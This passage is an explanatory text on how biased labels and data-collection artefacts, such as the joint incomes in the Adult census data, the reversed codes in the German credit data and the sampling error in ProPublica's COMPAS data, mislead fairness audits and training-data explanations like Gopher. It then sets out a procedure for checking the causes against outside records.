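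The discrimination was already known when Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher. The judgment was eight years old, and they chose datasets whose biases other researchers had already studied. This makes it a reasonable but not very demanding test of whether Gopher can find a known problem. They had asked about a racial gap, so it isn't surprising that race appeared in the answer. "Fits no relevant description" is more useful because it rules out one legitimate reason for a frisk and gives an investigator something to ask the police about.

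Most of these records are probably right about whether a frisk took place. The recorded reasons are less reliable, because the form contains only the officer's version and offers vague boxes to tick, such as "furtive movements".

### When the test labels share the prejudice

Gopher could find this pattern because the statistical parity gap doesn't depend on the recorded labels. The equal opportunity gap usually does, so if prejudice affected those labels, it also affects the measurement.

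Suppose that all 500 women at the bank with a good credit history would have repaid a loan, as would all 500 such men, and that nobody else would have. Now suppose instead that none of the 200 refused women would have repaid:

| Gap between men and women | All 200 would have repaid | None would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 20 points | 20 points |
| Equal opportunity, by the officers' decisions | 0 points | 0 points |
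| Equal opportunity, by true repayment | 40 points (100% against 60%) | 0 points |

There is no equal opportunity gap for Gopher to explain when it is measured against the officers' decisions, whether the refusals were unjust or correct. Statistical parity shows a 20-point gap in both cases, and Gopher would return the same women with the same responsibility in each.

The recorded labels also make a fair model look inaccurate and biased. If all 200 women would have repaid, the ideal model approves everyone with a good history. Measured against the officers' decisions, it makes 200 mistakes and is 90% accurate, while the model that copies the officers is 100% accurate. The ideal model is also counted as wrongly approving 200 of the 700 women the officers refused, or 29%, and none of the 500 men they refused. An audit that compared these error rates would report a bias in favour of women.

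Ceccon and colleagues warn that biased labels are likely to go undetected when the training and test data share the same bias. They usually do, because developers normally split one dataset in two. Ceccon and colleagues kept the original test labels in their own experiments, so they could see that flipping every favourable training label for women in a set of chest X-rays raised the equal opportunity gap from 1 point to 48.

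They also found that the gap can hide some of the harm biased labels cause. In datasets whose features revealed little about group membership, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels made the models miss more deserving people in both groups, so the gap grew less.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A widely used medical algorithm had this problem, and its predictions looked fair when tested against its own label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

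The program used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the next year. It did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore compare each score with what the patient cost and how ill the patient was.

The scores were about equally accurate for both groups in predicting costs, but not in predicting illness. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for White patients cost $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

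Health systems spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Even if every bill were correct, a program that predicted the bills perfectly would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

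They then trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Someone who judged both models by cost would therefore have preferred the more biased model, just as the officers' decisions make the bank's fair model look inaccurate.

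The bills accurately record unequal care, but it is debatable how much of the inequality is historical discrimination. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of bias among doctors and of justified mistrust among Black patients. In one trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Some of the gap in spending probably comes from unfair treatment by the health system, and some from inequality outside it.

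Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a second outcome, not by using a training-data explanation. A tool like Gopher would have needed the same second outcome to be much help. A statistical parity test would have shown a gap in favour of Black patients, who qualified automatically at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. A test of how well the scores predicted costs would have shown almost no gap.

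An analyst could have run Gopher on a cost model, with illness as the standard, to find which records kept sick Black patients below the cut-off. It might have returned patients with several chronic conditions and low bills, perhaps those who had seen few specialists, and that would have been a useful lead on why the care was cheaper. But anyone who had thought to measure illness would already have found the main problem, and the obvious remedy is to change the label for everyone instead of deleting some patients' records.

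This also casts doubt on the health survey in which Surve and Pradhan traced a racial gap to people with cancer. Their model predicted use of medical care, which reflects treatment received and may understate need in the same way. The racial gap in unmet need could have been quite different.

### How many hidden cases would change the result

Often nobody has recorded the outcome a tool is meant to predict. Courts in the United States use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train and test these tools on arrests. A record of no new arrest can be accurate even if the person committed another crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call such people hidden recidivists and ask how many there would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness.

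How much unequal policing affects arrest records depends on the type of crime. There is evidence that police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often as white people, although surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing isn't a major factor.

They simplify by assuming that there are no false arrests and that only white defendants have hidden offences, which amounts to counting how many more of them there are than among Black defendants. The share of reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rated low-risk then lies between two limits:

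missed / (rearrested + hidden) ≤ true miss rate ≤ (missed + hidden) / (rearrested + hidden)

"Missed" people are those the tool rated low-risk but police later rearrested. The lower limit applies if the tool rated all the hidden recidivists high-risk, and the upper limit applies if it rated them all low-risk.

COMPAS, a commercial risk score, missed 48% of the white defendants whom police rearrested, a higher rate than for Black defendants. Police rearrested roughly 39 of every 100 white defendants in these data, and the tool missed about 19 of them. Suppose another 12 reoffended without being rearrested, which would bring the white reoffending rate up to the Black one. The true miss rate would then be anywhere from 37% to 60%, depending on how many of those 12 the tool had flagged. Fogliato and colleagues found that most ways of distributing the hidden cases made the racial disparities larger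 than they had appeared. This result weakens the argument some people had made that the disparities were only a by-product of different rearrest rates.

A much smaller number of hidden recidivists could overturn another result. COMPAS had passed a calibration test, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. In the worst case, it would have failed if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 were hidden recidivists. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many reoffenders could be hidden at each score, the number rose to 30.

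Accounting for hidden cases can also make an apparent bias disappear. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who committed new crimes had escaped arrest, the model could have been calibrated. A training-data explanation for the apparent overestimate would have identified records responsible for a bias that might not exist, and removing them could have made the model less fair.

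The same method works for the bank, which doesn't know how many of the 200 women would have repaid because it never lent to them. If h of them would have, the model approves 300 of the 300 + h creditworthy women and all the creditworthy men, so the equal opportunity gap is h / (300 + h):

| Refused women who would have repaid | True equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 20 | 6 points |
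| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 25 points |
| 200 | 40 points |

The analyst still doesn't know which row is right. But the reported gap of zero shouldn't reassure anyone, because it is wrong by 6 points if even a tenth of these women were creditworthy.

### Correcting labels by assumption

Some researchers have tried to recover the true labels, or at least a model that fits them, by making assumptions about how the prejudice worked. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers the case where some members of one group get an unfavourable label when they deserve a favourable one. It proves that, under certain conditions, a developer can train on the biased labels and still get the best possible classifier for the true labels by requiring the equal opportunity gap to be zero.

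This seems to contradict the bank example, where the gap was already zero and the model was still unfair. The difference is which women the officers refused. Suppose they had refused 200 of the 500 deserving women at random. The 300 they approved would then be a fair sample of all the deserving women, with about 180 working full-time and 120 part-time. A model that refused part-time women would approve about 180 of the 300, or 60%, and the recorded gap would be 40 points, the same as the true one. In the actual table, the officers approved no part-time women, so the test contains none of the deserving women whom the model refuses.

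The paper shows that even when refusals are random, the best classifier can be ruled out by requiring equalized odds, which means equal error rates across groups among both the deserving and the undeserving. This is because correct approvals of wrongly refused women would count as errors, as they did for the bank's fair model.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine someone who tries to label accurately but has a bias against a group. They assume that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. In the simplest version of their method, the correction for the disadvantaged group is then:

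true odds of a favourable label = recorded odds × e^λ

The program gives the group's favourable records more weight in training and its unfavourable ones less, without changing any labels. It then retrains the model and adjusts λ until the gap closes.

The officers approved none of the 200 part-time women, so the recorded odds of approval are zero, and reweighting cannot raise them. If the officers had approved 30, the odds would be 30/170, and giving women's approvals more than 5.7 times the weight of their refusals would lead the model to approve the whole group. Reweighting can therefore reduce a prejudice that had exceptions, but a model that fits the bank's data exactly would still refuse these women.

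The method also assumes that the true labels are fair by whichever measure the developer chose. With statistical parity, it assumes that men and women deserve loans equally often, which would be right if all 200 women would have repaid but wrong if none would. Jiang and Nachum tested the method on handwritten digits after relabelling a random 20% of the training images as 2s. Accuracy on correct labels was 88.2% without weights and 96.2% with them, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. But they had specified in advance that a tenth of the images should be 2s, and a bank seldom knows the equivalent figure for its applicants.

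### Signs of prejudice in the table

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure of label bias that doesn't need clean labels or an assumption about what each group deserves. They train a model on the recorded labels and test how well its scores separate favourable cases from unfavourable ones, both within each group and between groups. If the separation is worse for the disadvantaged group, its labels may be biased. When they flipped labels, the measure rose in almost all of their datasets, though barely in the COMPAS data.

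Those random flips made a group's labels look inconsistent, but the bank's officers were perfectly consistent. A model trained on their decisions gives every approved applicant a higher score than every refused one, for both men and women, so the measure is zero. Systematic prejudice can make a group's labels look more consistent than occasional mistakes would.

Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. They advise developers to find several possible labels and compare them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. One label the bank could use is whether the women it refused kept up payments on their other debts, which doesn't depend on its own officers' decisions.

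## Recognising faults of collection, coding and processing

A collection artefact can mislead a model even when nobody discriminated or entered a wrong decision. The table shows how each step of preparing the data could create such an artefact at the invented bank.

| Step | Fault at the bank | What an explanation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Staff file approved joint loans under the husband's name | The refused women who remain, but not the missing loans |
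| Measurement | Staff enter the couple's income for married applicants and personal income for single ones | "Married", or its mirror image, "single" |
| Coding | One branch uses 1 for part-time work, and the others use 1 for full-time work | A pattern with the wrong name |
| Processing | A program drops loans that are still running, unless the borrower has already defaulted | A range of dates, or nothing if the table has no dates |

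When an explanation includes attributes that affect how someone recorded a value, such as branch, date or marital status, analysts have reason to suspect an artefact. This is only a hint, because prejudice can also vary with these attributes.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets used in more than 500 articles on fairness. The three most popular were Adult (118 uses), the census income data used in Gopher's experiments; the COMPAS reoffending data (81); and the German credit data (35). All three have faults of collection, coding or processing.

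### Whose income the Adult data record

The Adult dataset has data on 48,842 people from a 1994 US survey and is used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women have incomes above that amount, and many researchers have treated the difference as evidence of discrimination.

Pradhan and colleagues present it as an established fact that the dataset reports income inconsistently, giving household income for married people. Since the dataset contains more married men than married women, this would tie being male to high income.

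*Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018) made an earlier, more tentative version of this claim. It introduced HypDB, a tool that checks whether other attributes explain a difference between groups in a database. After HypDB adjusted for such attributes, the shares with incomes above $50,000 were 25% for men and 23% for women. Marital status explained most of the original difference, followed by education. The paper notes that the income field holds adjusted gross income from tax forms, which depends on whether a couple files jointly, and so "could be household income".

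A year later, *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) cited this work as having shown that the field does report household income for married people, dropping the original "could be". Neither that paper nor the Gopher paper, which Babak Salimi also co-wrote, adds any evidence from the census documentation.

### What the census documentation shows

The dataset's own page is ambiguous about which kind of income the label measures. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) describes the label as a person's income, but the rule for selecting records includes the condition "AGI>100", and AGI is the survey's abbreviation for adjusted gross income. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), the page for a larger sister dataset, says that its label comes from "total person income", whereas Adult used adjusted gross income, and warns that the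 two labels may behave differently.

Adjusted gross income is income from taxable sources minus certain items, such as alimony and some pension contributions. According to IPUMS CPS, a service that distributes the survey's data, the Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates tax returns rather than asking respondents for it. Fabris and colleagues describe Adult's attributes as self-reported, which is wrong for the label if the label is adjusted gross income.

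IPUMS defines the field as an individual's income, but a joint tax return has a single adjusted gross income for both spouses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1996*, a codebook from two years after the Adult survey, lists the field among the tax items on each person's record. It lists a filing-status field nearby, with three codes for couples who file jointly.

The most useful clue is a note in *UH_AGI_A1*, the IPUMS CPS entry for this field from 1992 to 2010. The field covers all persons, but the "value is from tax filing unit head". For a couple filing jointly, the amount is therefore the total on their return, not either spouse's own figure. It is unclear from the note whether the other spouse's record repeats the amount or shows zero.

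### The missing wives

The data themselves help to answer that question. Adult comes in two files, and the main one has 32,561 records:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 21,790 | 10,771 |
| Listed as husband or wife | 13,193 | 1,568 |
| Husbands or wives above $50,000 | 45% | 48% |
| Everyone else above $50,000 | 9% | 5% |

The Adult dataset has more than eight husbands for every wife. This is very strange for a survey of whole households, because if it records a husband, it should usually record the wife he lives with too. Adult includes only people with working hours, which excludes wives without jobs, but most married American women of working age had jobs in 1994.

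The most likely explanation is that the census file recorded a couple's joint income under one spouse, usually the husband, and zero under the other. The rule "AGI>100" would then have removed most working wives from the Adult dataset.

The incomes of the remaining wives support this. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated that $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's individual incomes in 1994, so only about 11% of women earned more. In Adult, 48% of wives are recorded as above $50,000. Working wives may have been more likely than other women to earn that much, but hardly four times as likely. Most of these figures probably show a couple's combined income.

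The household-income claim therefore seems essentially right for couples who filed jointly. "Household" is slightly too broad, since the couple's income doesn't include the income of a grown child or lodger who files separately.

Joint income alone wouldn't create a gap between men and women, however. If both spouses were in the data with the same joint income, marriage would raise the recorded incomes of both sexes equally. The gap arises because the husbands are in the data and most of the wives are not. Suppose the women in the file were married as often as the men, at 61%, and the shares above $50,000 stayed the same:

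0.61 × 48% + 0.39 × 5% ≈ 31%

That is also the men's share, so the 20-point gap would disappear. American women did earn less than men in 1994, but Adult's label is a poor measure of how much less.

HypDB's explanation by attributes identified marital status, and the tax documentation gave a reason. Finding the missing wives required a count of husbands and wives and some knowledge of how the survey works. An outlier detector would have helped little, because a married man with a high income is one of the most ordinary records in the data, and a detector can't flag people missing from the data.

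The best repair is to go back to the census file and use each person's own income for both the label and the selection rule. Salimi and colleagues instead inserted and deleted records until income no longer depended on sex or marital status among people who were otherwise alike. Their most flexible method removed almost half of the discrimination, by their own measure, and reduced accuracy by 1%. Changing the records this way weakens the false pattern but doesn't recover anyone's actual income.

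### How a ranking can hide a large artefact

Gopher's results on Adult show how hard it can be to recognise such a fault from an explanation. One pattern in the Gopher paper's opening example is husbands who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. Pradhan and colleagues call this group the major source of the gender bias and attribute it to household income. But joint tax returns affect husbands in every kind of job, so correcting only this group would leave most of the fault in place.

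The patterns in the paper's main experiments mostly describe people who aren't married:

| Pattern | Support | Bias removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45 or over, divorced or separated | 6.27% | 11.0% | 1.8 |
| People aged 45 or over, divorced, separated or widowed | 9.1% | 13.3% | 1.5 |
| Women who never married | 14.3% | 19.1% | 1.3 |

These people usually file their own tax returns, so their labels are more likely than most to reflect their own incomes. Deleting them narrows the gap by removing women with low incomes, but it also discards some of the most reliable records in the dataset. The best update for the second group changed their marital status to married, which removed 13.8% of the bias. This is good evidence that marital status matters, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the marital status data.

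Deleting all married people, about 47% of the data, removes almost all of the bias, but Pradhan and colleagues say this pattern scores too low to reach the final list. The score is the fraction of bias removed divided by support, the fraction of the data that the subset covers, so a subset that covers 47% of the data can score at most 1 / 0.47, or about 2.1. A subset that covers 5% reaches the same score by removing only 11% of the bias. This puts any artefact that affects half of the records at a severe disadvantage against a small group with a modest effect.

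But dividing by support can't fully explain the married group's absence from the table, at least if the published figures are right. Its score of 2.1 is higher than any in the table, and the group would still come first if deleting it removed only 83% of the bias.

Inaccurate estimates are a more likely cause. Gopher ranks patterns by estimated responsibility, and its estimates for the neural network trained on Adult were far too low. The married group could therefore have a low estimated score despite a high true one.

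An analyst can guard against both problems by retraining the model once without each broad category, such as married people, the self-employed or one branch's customers, and listing the results separately from the ranking. For a dataset like Adult, this takes only a few dozen retrainings. If removing a category closes nearly the whole gap, it is worth checking how that category was recorded, even if it makes up half of the data and nobody would consider deleting it.

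### The effect of the $50,000 line

Ding and colleagues examined another choice behind Adult's label, the decision to split income at $50,000. Adult contains only the result of the split, so they had to find the original incomes. They took the 1994 survey data from IPUMS and searched more than 400 variables for matches to Adult's columns. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and a very close one for country of origin. The reconstruction has 49,531 records, slightly more than Adult, probably because they could not apply one of the original selection rules.

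They then moved the income threshold in steps from about $6,000 to $70,000, training a new model each time. The statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap both changed substantially. Closing either gap reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income, than when it was near $50,000.

The high $50,000 threshold also makes models look more accurate for women than for men. A standard logistic regression model was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women. But a rule that put every woman below $50,000 would be right about 89% of the time, because so few women in the data are above the threshold.

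Adult's $50,000 income threshold affects any training-data explanation, because moving it changes which records have the favourable label. The threshold isn't an error, since the labels can all be correct under that rule. But if a subset is responsible for the gap at $50,000 and not at $40,000, the explanation depends partly on a round number chosen in the 1990s. No outlier detector or search over Adult's records could test this, because the dataset doesn't include exact incomes.

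Ding and colleagues also built replacement datasets from a larger and newer census survey. The one for predicting income uses each person's total income for both the label and the selection rule, so joint tax returns should not distort it as they do in Adult. Users can also change the income threshold that separates the two labels. In the accompanying datasheet, Ding and colleagues warn against relying on the data alone for substantive research into inequality.

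### When "women" includes men

The German credit data have a different problem. Researchers misread the codes because the version most of them use came with a faulty code list. The data describe people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the label shows whether each person paid every instalment on time. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on the coding errors and a corrected version of the data called South German Credit.

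One column records whether a borrower was a foreign worker. According to the original list, fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German, which is hard to believe of a German regional bank. The list had the two codes reversed. The three-standard-deviation rule would flag the rare value in this column because fewer than a tenth of the records have it, but it would flag the same people whichever way the codes were labelled. Only someone who knows roughly who the bank's customers were would notice the error.

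Another column combines sex and marital status. Fabris and colleagues explain that one of its codes covers both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated. The original list gives each code to one sex only, which made it seem possible to tell men from women. The corrected version describes the code accurately, but nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this column because the bank's data had already merged the two groups.

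This undermines the sex condition in Gopher's top pattern for the German data, women aged 45 or over. If Pradhan and colleagues took sex from the combined column, as other researchers did, the pattern actually selects people aged 45 or over with the mixed code. Some are women who were or had been married, and some may be men who never married.

The calculation is still valid. The model was trained only on codes, and deleting the records with this code and these ages reduced the gap by 55.2% whatever the code means. Age is a separate column, and the gap is between older and younger people, so mixing up the sexes doesn't distort it either. Fabris and colleagues likewise say that the reversed foreign-worker code doesn't affect numerical results but can mislead anyone who tries to interpret them.

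However, people are meant to interpret a training-data explanation. An investigator who read "women aged 45 or over" might look for a loan officer who favoured older women, or for a reason why older women repaid so reliably, but that group might not exist. The suggested update, which changes these women into men under 45, has the same problem, because only the change in age has a clear meaning.

The explanation is still useful for finding records. It identifies about 40 rows on which much of the gap depends, and an investigator with the bank's original files could look up who these people were. Without the files, the safest description of them is "aged 45 or over, with this code for sex and marital status". Other patterns found in these data, such as those based on credit history or the number of dependants, need the same caution until someone has checked their codes against the corrected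 list.

Miscoding does more damage when sex is the protected attribute. Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 20 points. If 40% of the people coded as women are really men, and they are approved as often as other men, the apparent approval rate for women is:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%

The measured gap falls to 12 points. A real gap could also disappear or reverse if single men differ from other men. Researchers still measured gaps between men and women in the German data for years after Grömping's report.

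### Borrowers the bank never accepted

The German data also have a sampling problem that correcting the codes can't solve. They include only people whom the bank considered creditworthy enough for a loan, so nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

This could produce the pattern that Gopher found. Suppose 100 older women and 100 younger men applied for loans, and 80 in each group would have repaid. If the officers lent only to the 40 safest women, all 40 might repay. If they lent to all the men, 80% would repay. Older women would look like much better risks in the data, although the groups were equally reliable and the officers had treated the women worse. Deleting the 40 women's records would reduce the model's preference for older women, but those records would be accurate.

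There is no evidence that this particular bank did so, and an investigator would need the refused applications to find out.

Whoever compiled the dataset also included a larger share of the bad loans than of the good ones, to make the two classes more equal in size. This can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 4% of one group and 8% of another default, and the sample keeps every bad loan but only a tenth of the good ones. For every 100 borrowers in the first group, the sample has 4 bad loans and 9.6 good ones, so 29.4% are bad. In the second group, it has 8 bad loans and 9.2 good ones, so 46.5% are bad. The sampling has widened the gap between the groups from 4 percentage points to about 17.

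A model trained on this sample without a correction would learn the larger difference. Gopher might then find a subset that accounts for much of the gap, even though every record in it could be correct. The sampling rule would need fixing instead, and it is recorded in the documentation, not in any row.

### Reoffenders who should not have been in the data

ProPublica, a news organisation, compiled the COMPAS data to test whether a commercial risk score was biased against Black defendants. It collected scores from 2013 and 2014 for people in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new offences in the following two years.

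A person counts as not having reoffended only if they were observed for the full two years, so ProPublica left out people with a shorter follow-up and no new offence. But it kept people with an equally short follow-up if they had already reoffended. As a result, the data for people scored late in the period include only those who reoffended.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the number of defendants by the date of their score and found that ProPublica had not applied the same cut-off date to everyone. Correcting this lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. He estimated that the dataset had over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. The two rates are consistent with this estimate, since the data contain about 45 reoffenders for every 55 people who did not reoffend, and a rate of 36.2% would require only about 31.

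The effect on measures of fairness varies. Suppose a score rates 60% of reoffenders and 30% of other people as high-risk, and the extra reoffenders have the same mix of scores as the rest:

| | With the extra reoffenders | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who reoffended | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Reoffenders rated low-risk | 40% | 40% |
| High-risk people who reoffended | 62% | 53% |

The share of reoffenders whom the score misses doesn't change, because it depends only on how the score treats reoffenders. The share of high-risk people who go on to reoffend is 9 points too high. Barenstein found the same pattern in the real data. The error had little effect on false positive and false negative rates but substantially changed reoffending rates and how often the score's predictions came true. It probably also inflated the rearrest rate of roughly 39% for white defendants, which Fogliato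 and colleagues used to estimate the effect of hidden offences.

An outlier detector and a training-data explanation would probably both miss this fault. The extra people really did reoffend, their records look like those of other reoffenders, and there are too many of them to be unusual. Gopher could describe them only if the table included the date of the score, and researchers predicting reoffending have little reason to keep that column. Even with the date, the extra reoffenders might account for almost none of the gap between racial groups if they made up similar proportions of both groups.

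If a researcher kept the scoring date as an input, the model could learn that everyone scored after a certain day reoffends. Fabris and colleagues call this data leakage, meaning that an input gives away the label for a reason that won't hold in real use. Surprisingly high accuracy for a narrow range of dates would be a good reason to check how the compilers chose their records.

ProPublica matched people's scores to their criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth, which could have caused further errors. Fabris and colleagues report that some of the matches are wrong. If a person changes their surname and is later arrested, the search may miss the arrest and the data will show no new offence. In a country where women change their surnames more often than men, such misses could make women look less likely to reoffend than they are. An explanation might then identify a group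 of young women with no recorded reoffending, but each row would look the same as one for a person who had not reoffended.

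## Confirming the cause from the data's origin

An investigator who has traced the invented bank's gap to the 200 refused women still has to find out why the table lists them as refused. At least three histories would have produced the same 2,000 rows:

- Prejudice: the officers distrusted women who worked part-time and refused them. All 200 would have repaid.
- An unrecorded risk: the 200 women worked at a factory that was about to close. The officers knew this and refused them, and most would have defaulted. The table has no column for the employer.
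- A software fault: the officers approved the women, who went on to repay their loans, but a program saved the approvals as refusals.

### Why the rows cannot settle the cause

Any method that uses only the rows must produce the same result in all three cases. That includes the bias measures that Ceccon and colleagues compute without outside information.

Probability theory gives the same result:

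P(prejudice | table) / P(fault | table) = [P(prejudice) / P(fault)] × [P(table | prejudice) / P(table | fault)]

If both histories were certain to produce this table, the last fraction is 1, so someone who thought prejudice five times as likely as a software fault before seeing the table should still think it five times as likely afterwards.

Real tables often contain more clues. Suppose the bank's table had dates, and the refusals of part-time women began on the day the bank installed new software. A software fault would explain the timing, which would be a coincidence if the cause were prejudice. But the investigator would have to find the installation date outside the table.

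*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proves a narrower version of this argument with two imaginary lenders. One lender has a measure of applicants' financial activity, and its most accurate score adds points for belonging to the group that repays more often. The other lender's most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between the groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. But the numbers are the same for both lenders: 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and an applicant with score r repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)). No test based only on scores, groups and repayment can distinguish the lenders.

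An auditor who could also see the applicants' other features might notice the difference. But according to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), even tests that use these features can't distinguish the two cases if the features have the same joint distribution in both. The paper adds that a fairness test based on causes can distinguish them, but someone has to supply the causes, which the investigator at the bank is still trying to find.

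### Assumptions in place of evidence

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, showed that guarantees of fairness depend on assumptions about how measurements relate to the qualities that matter. A college may want to admit students with grit, for example, but it can only see their answers to a survey about grit. They describe two common assumptions:

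- "What you see is what you get": the measurements closely match the real qualities. A procedure that gives similar scores to people with similar measurements is then fair to people who really are similar.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same qualities, so any large difference in their measurements comes from the way someone measured or treated them. A procedure that gives the groups similar results then avoids discrimination.

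If the groups really differ, equalising their results can discriminate against the better-qualified group. At the bank, the assumption "what you see is what you get" fits the history with the unrecorded risk, because the refusals match the women's real chances of repaying. The assumption "we're all equal" fits both prejudice and the software fault, so it supports closing the gap but doesn't identify which of the two is the cause.

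Friedler and colleagues note that some people adopt "we're all equal" as a policy because they think decisions should ignore disadvantages outside a person's control. Someone could make this argument about the women whose factory was closing. Finding out where the data came from would not settle whether that argument is right.

A 2021 version of *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* points out that accepting training data as given is also an assumption, because it implies that the data contain no structural bias. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) argues that in criminal justice, people have to make some assumption of this kind because they usually can't measure true reoffending rates.

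A more specific assumption is easier to check. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, ask users to write the suspected cause of bias as a short program. In one example, lenders reject 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay. A neural network estimates who deserves approval, the program applies the assumed bias, and training compares the result with the recorded labels. For a bias that only causes wrong refusals:

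P(recorded approval) = P(deserves approval) × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a deserving applicant gets a wrong refusal. If a lender approved 60% of a group, several values of p fit the records equally well:

| Assumed p | Share of the group that deserved approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% |

The recorded approval rate for the bank's 200 women is zero, which means that none of them deserved a loan if p is 0%, but any number of them could have if p is 100%. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't reliably learn both the bias and the true labels from biased data, so they take p from domain knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels.

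They tested the method on data about 856 students, in which annotators had predicted who would pass an exam. The researchers who collected these predictions had primed the annotators to underrate male students. When given the rate of bias, the method predicted the real exam results better than the other corrections they tried. The other corrections looked better when the models were scored against the annotators' predictions instead, so without the exam results they would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

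In a simulation with a true bias rate of 30%, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm. Leaving out part of the cause did more harm. On a set of celebrity photographs with labelling errors, correcting for three attributes linked to the errors worked much better than correcting for one. A rough estimate of how often a fault occurs may therefore be good enough, but the investigator still has to identify the fault.

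### Testing the rival causes

The following procedure turns suspicions about a subset into predictions that an investigator can check:

1. Write down every plausible cause, including the possibility that the records are sound.
2. For each cause, list what should exist outside the table if it is true.
3. Start with a source for which the causes predict different things.
4. Check a random sample of the subset and a sample of similar people outside it.
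5. Drop the causes whose predictions fail. If they all fail, look for a cause that isn't on the list.

For the bank, the predictions might look like this:

| Source | Prejudice | Unrecorded risk | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to applicants | Refusals | Refusals | Approvals |
| Officers' notes | Doubts about women's working hours | The factory's closure | Reasons for approval |
| Payment records | No loans | No loans | Loans and repayments |
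| The women's other debts | Mostly repaid | Many defaults | Mostly repaid |
| Software logs | No changed decisions | No changed decisions | Approvals changed to refusals |

Suppose the investigator initially gives prejudice a 50% chance of being the cause, the unrecorded risk 30% and the software fault 20%. The letters in a random sample of ten women's files are all refusals. This practically rules out a software fault that affected all 200, so the chances become 50/80, or about 63%, for prejudice and 37% for the unrecorded risk. Reading more letters won't help the investigator decide between these two, because the officers sent refusals in both cases. The investigator has to check the notes or the women's other debts.

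Several causes can also be present at once. If a program had altered 20 of the 200 decisions and the officers had refused the other 180 women, a sample of ten letters would miss all the altered ones about a third of the time, and a sample of 30 would do so about 3% of the time.

If the notes mention the factory's closure, the investigator should test that explanation by checking whether the officers approved part-time men who worked there. If they did, they applied the risk only to women, and the refusals were discriminatory even though the risk was real. The investigator should check the men's files in any case, because the approvals of part-time men contribute as much to the bank's gap as the refusals of women.

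### Choosing a source

Codebooks define the values in a table, and labelling instructions give the rules that labellers were supposed to follow. Codebooks helped reveal the joint incomes in the census data and the reversed codes in the German credit data. At the bank, a rule in the lending manual to refuse women who worked part-time would show that the prejudice was company policy. Even if the manual had no such rule, the officers could still have been prejudiced, because they may have ignored the manual.

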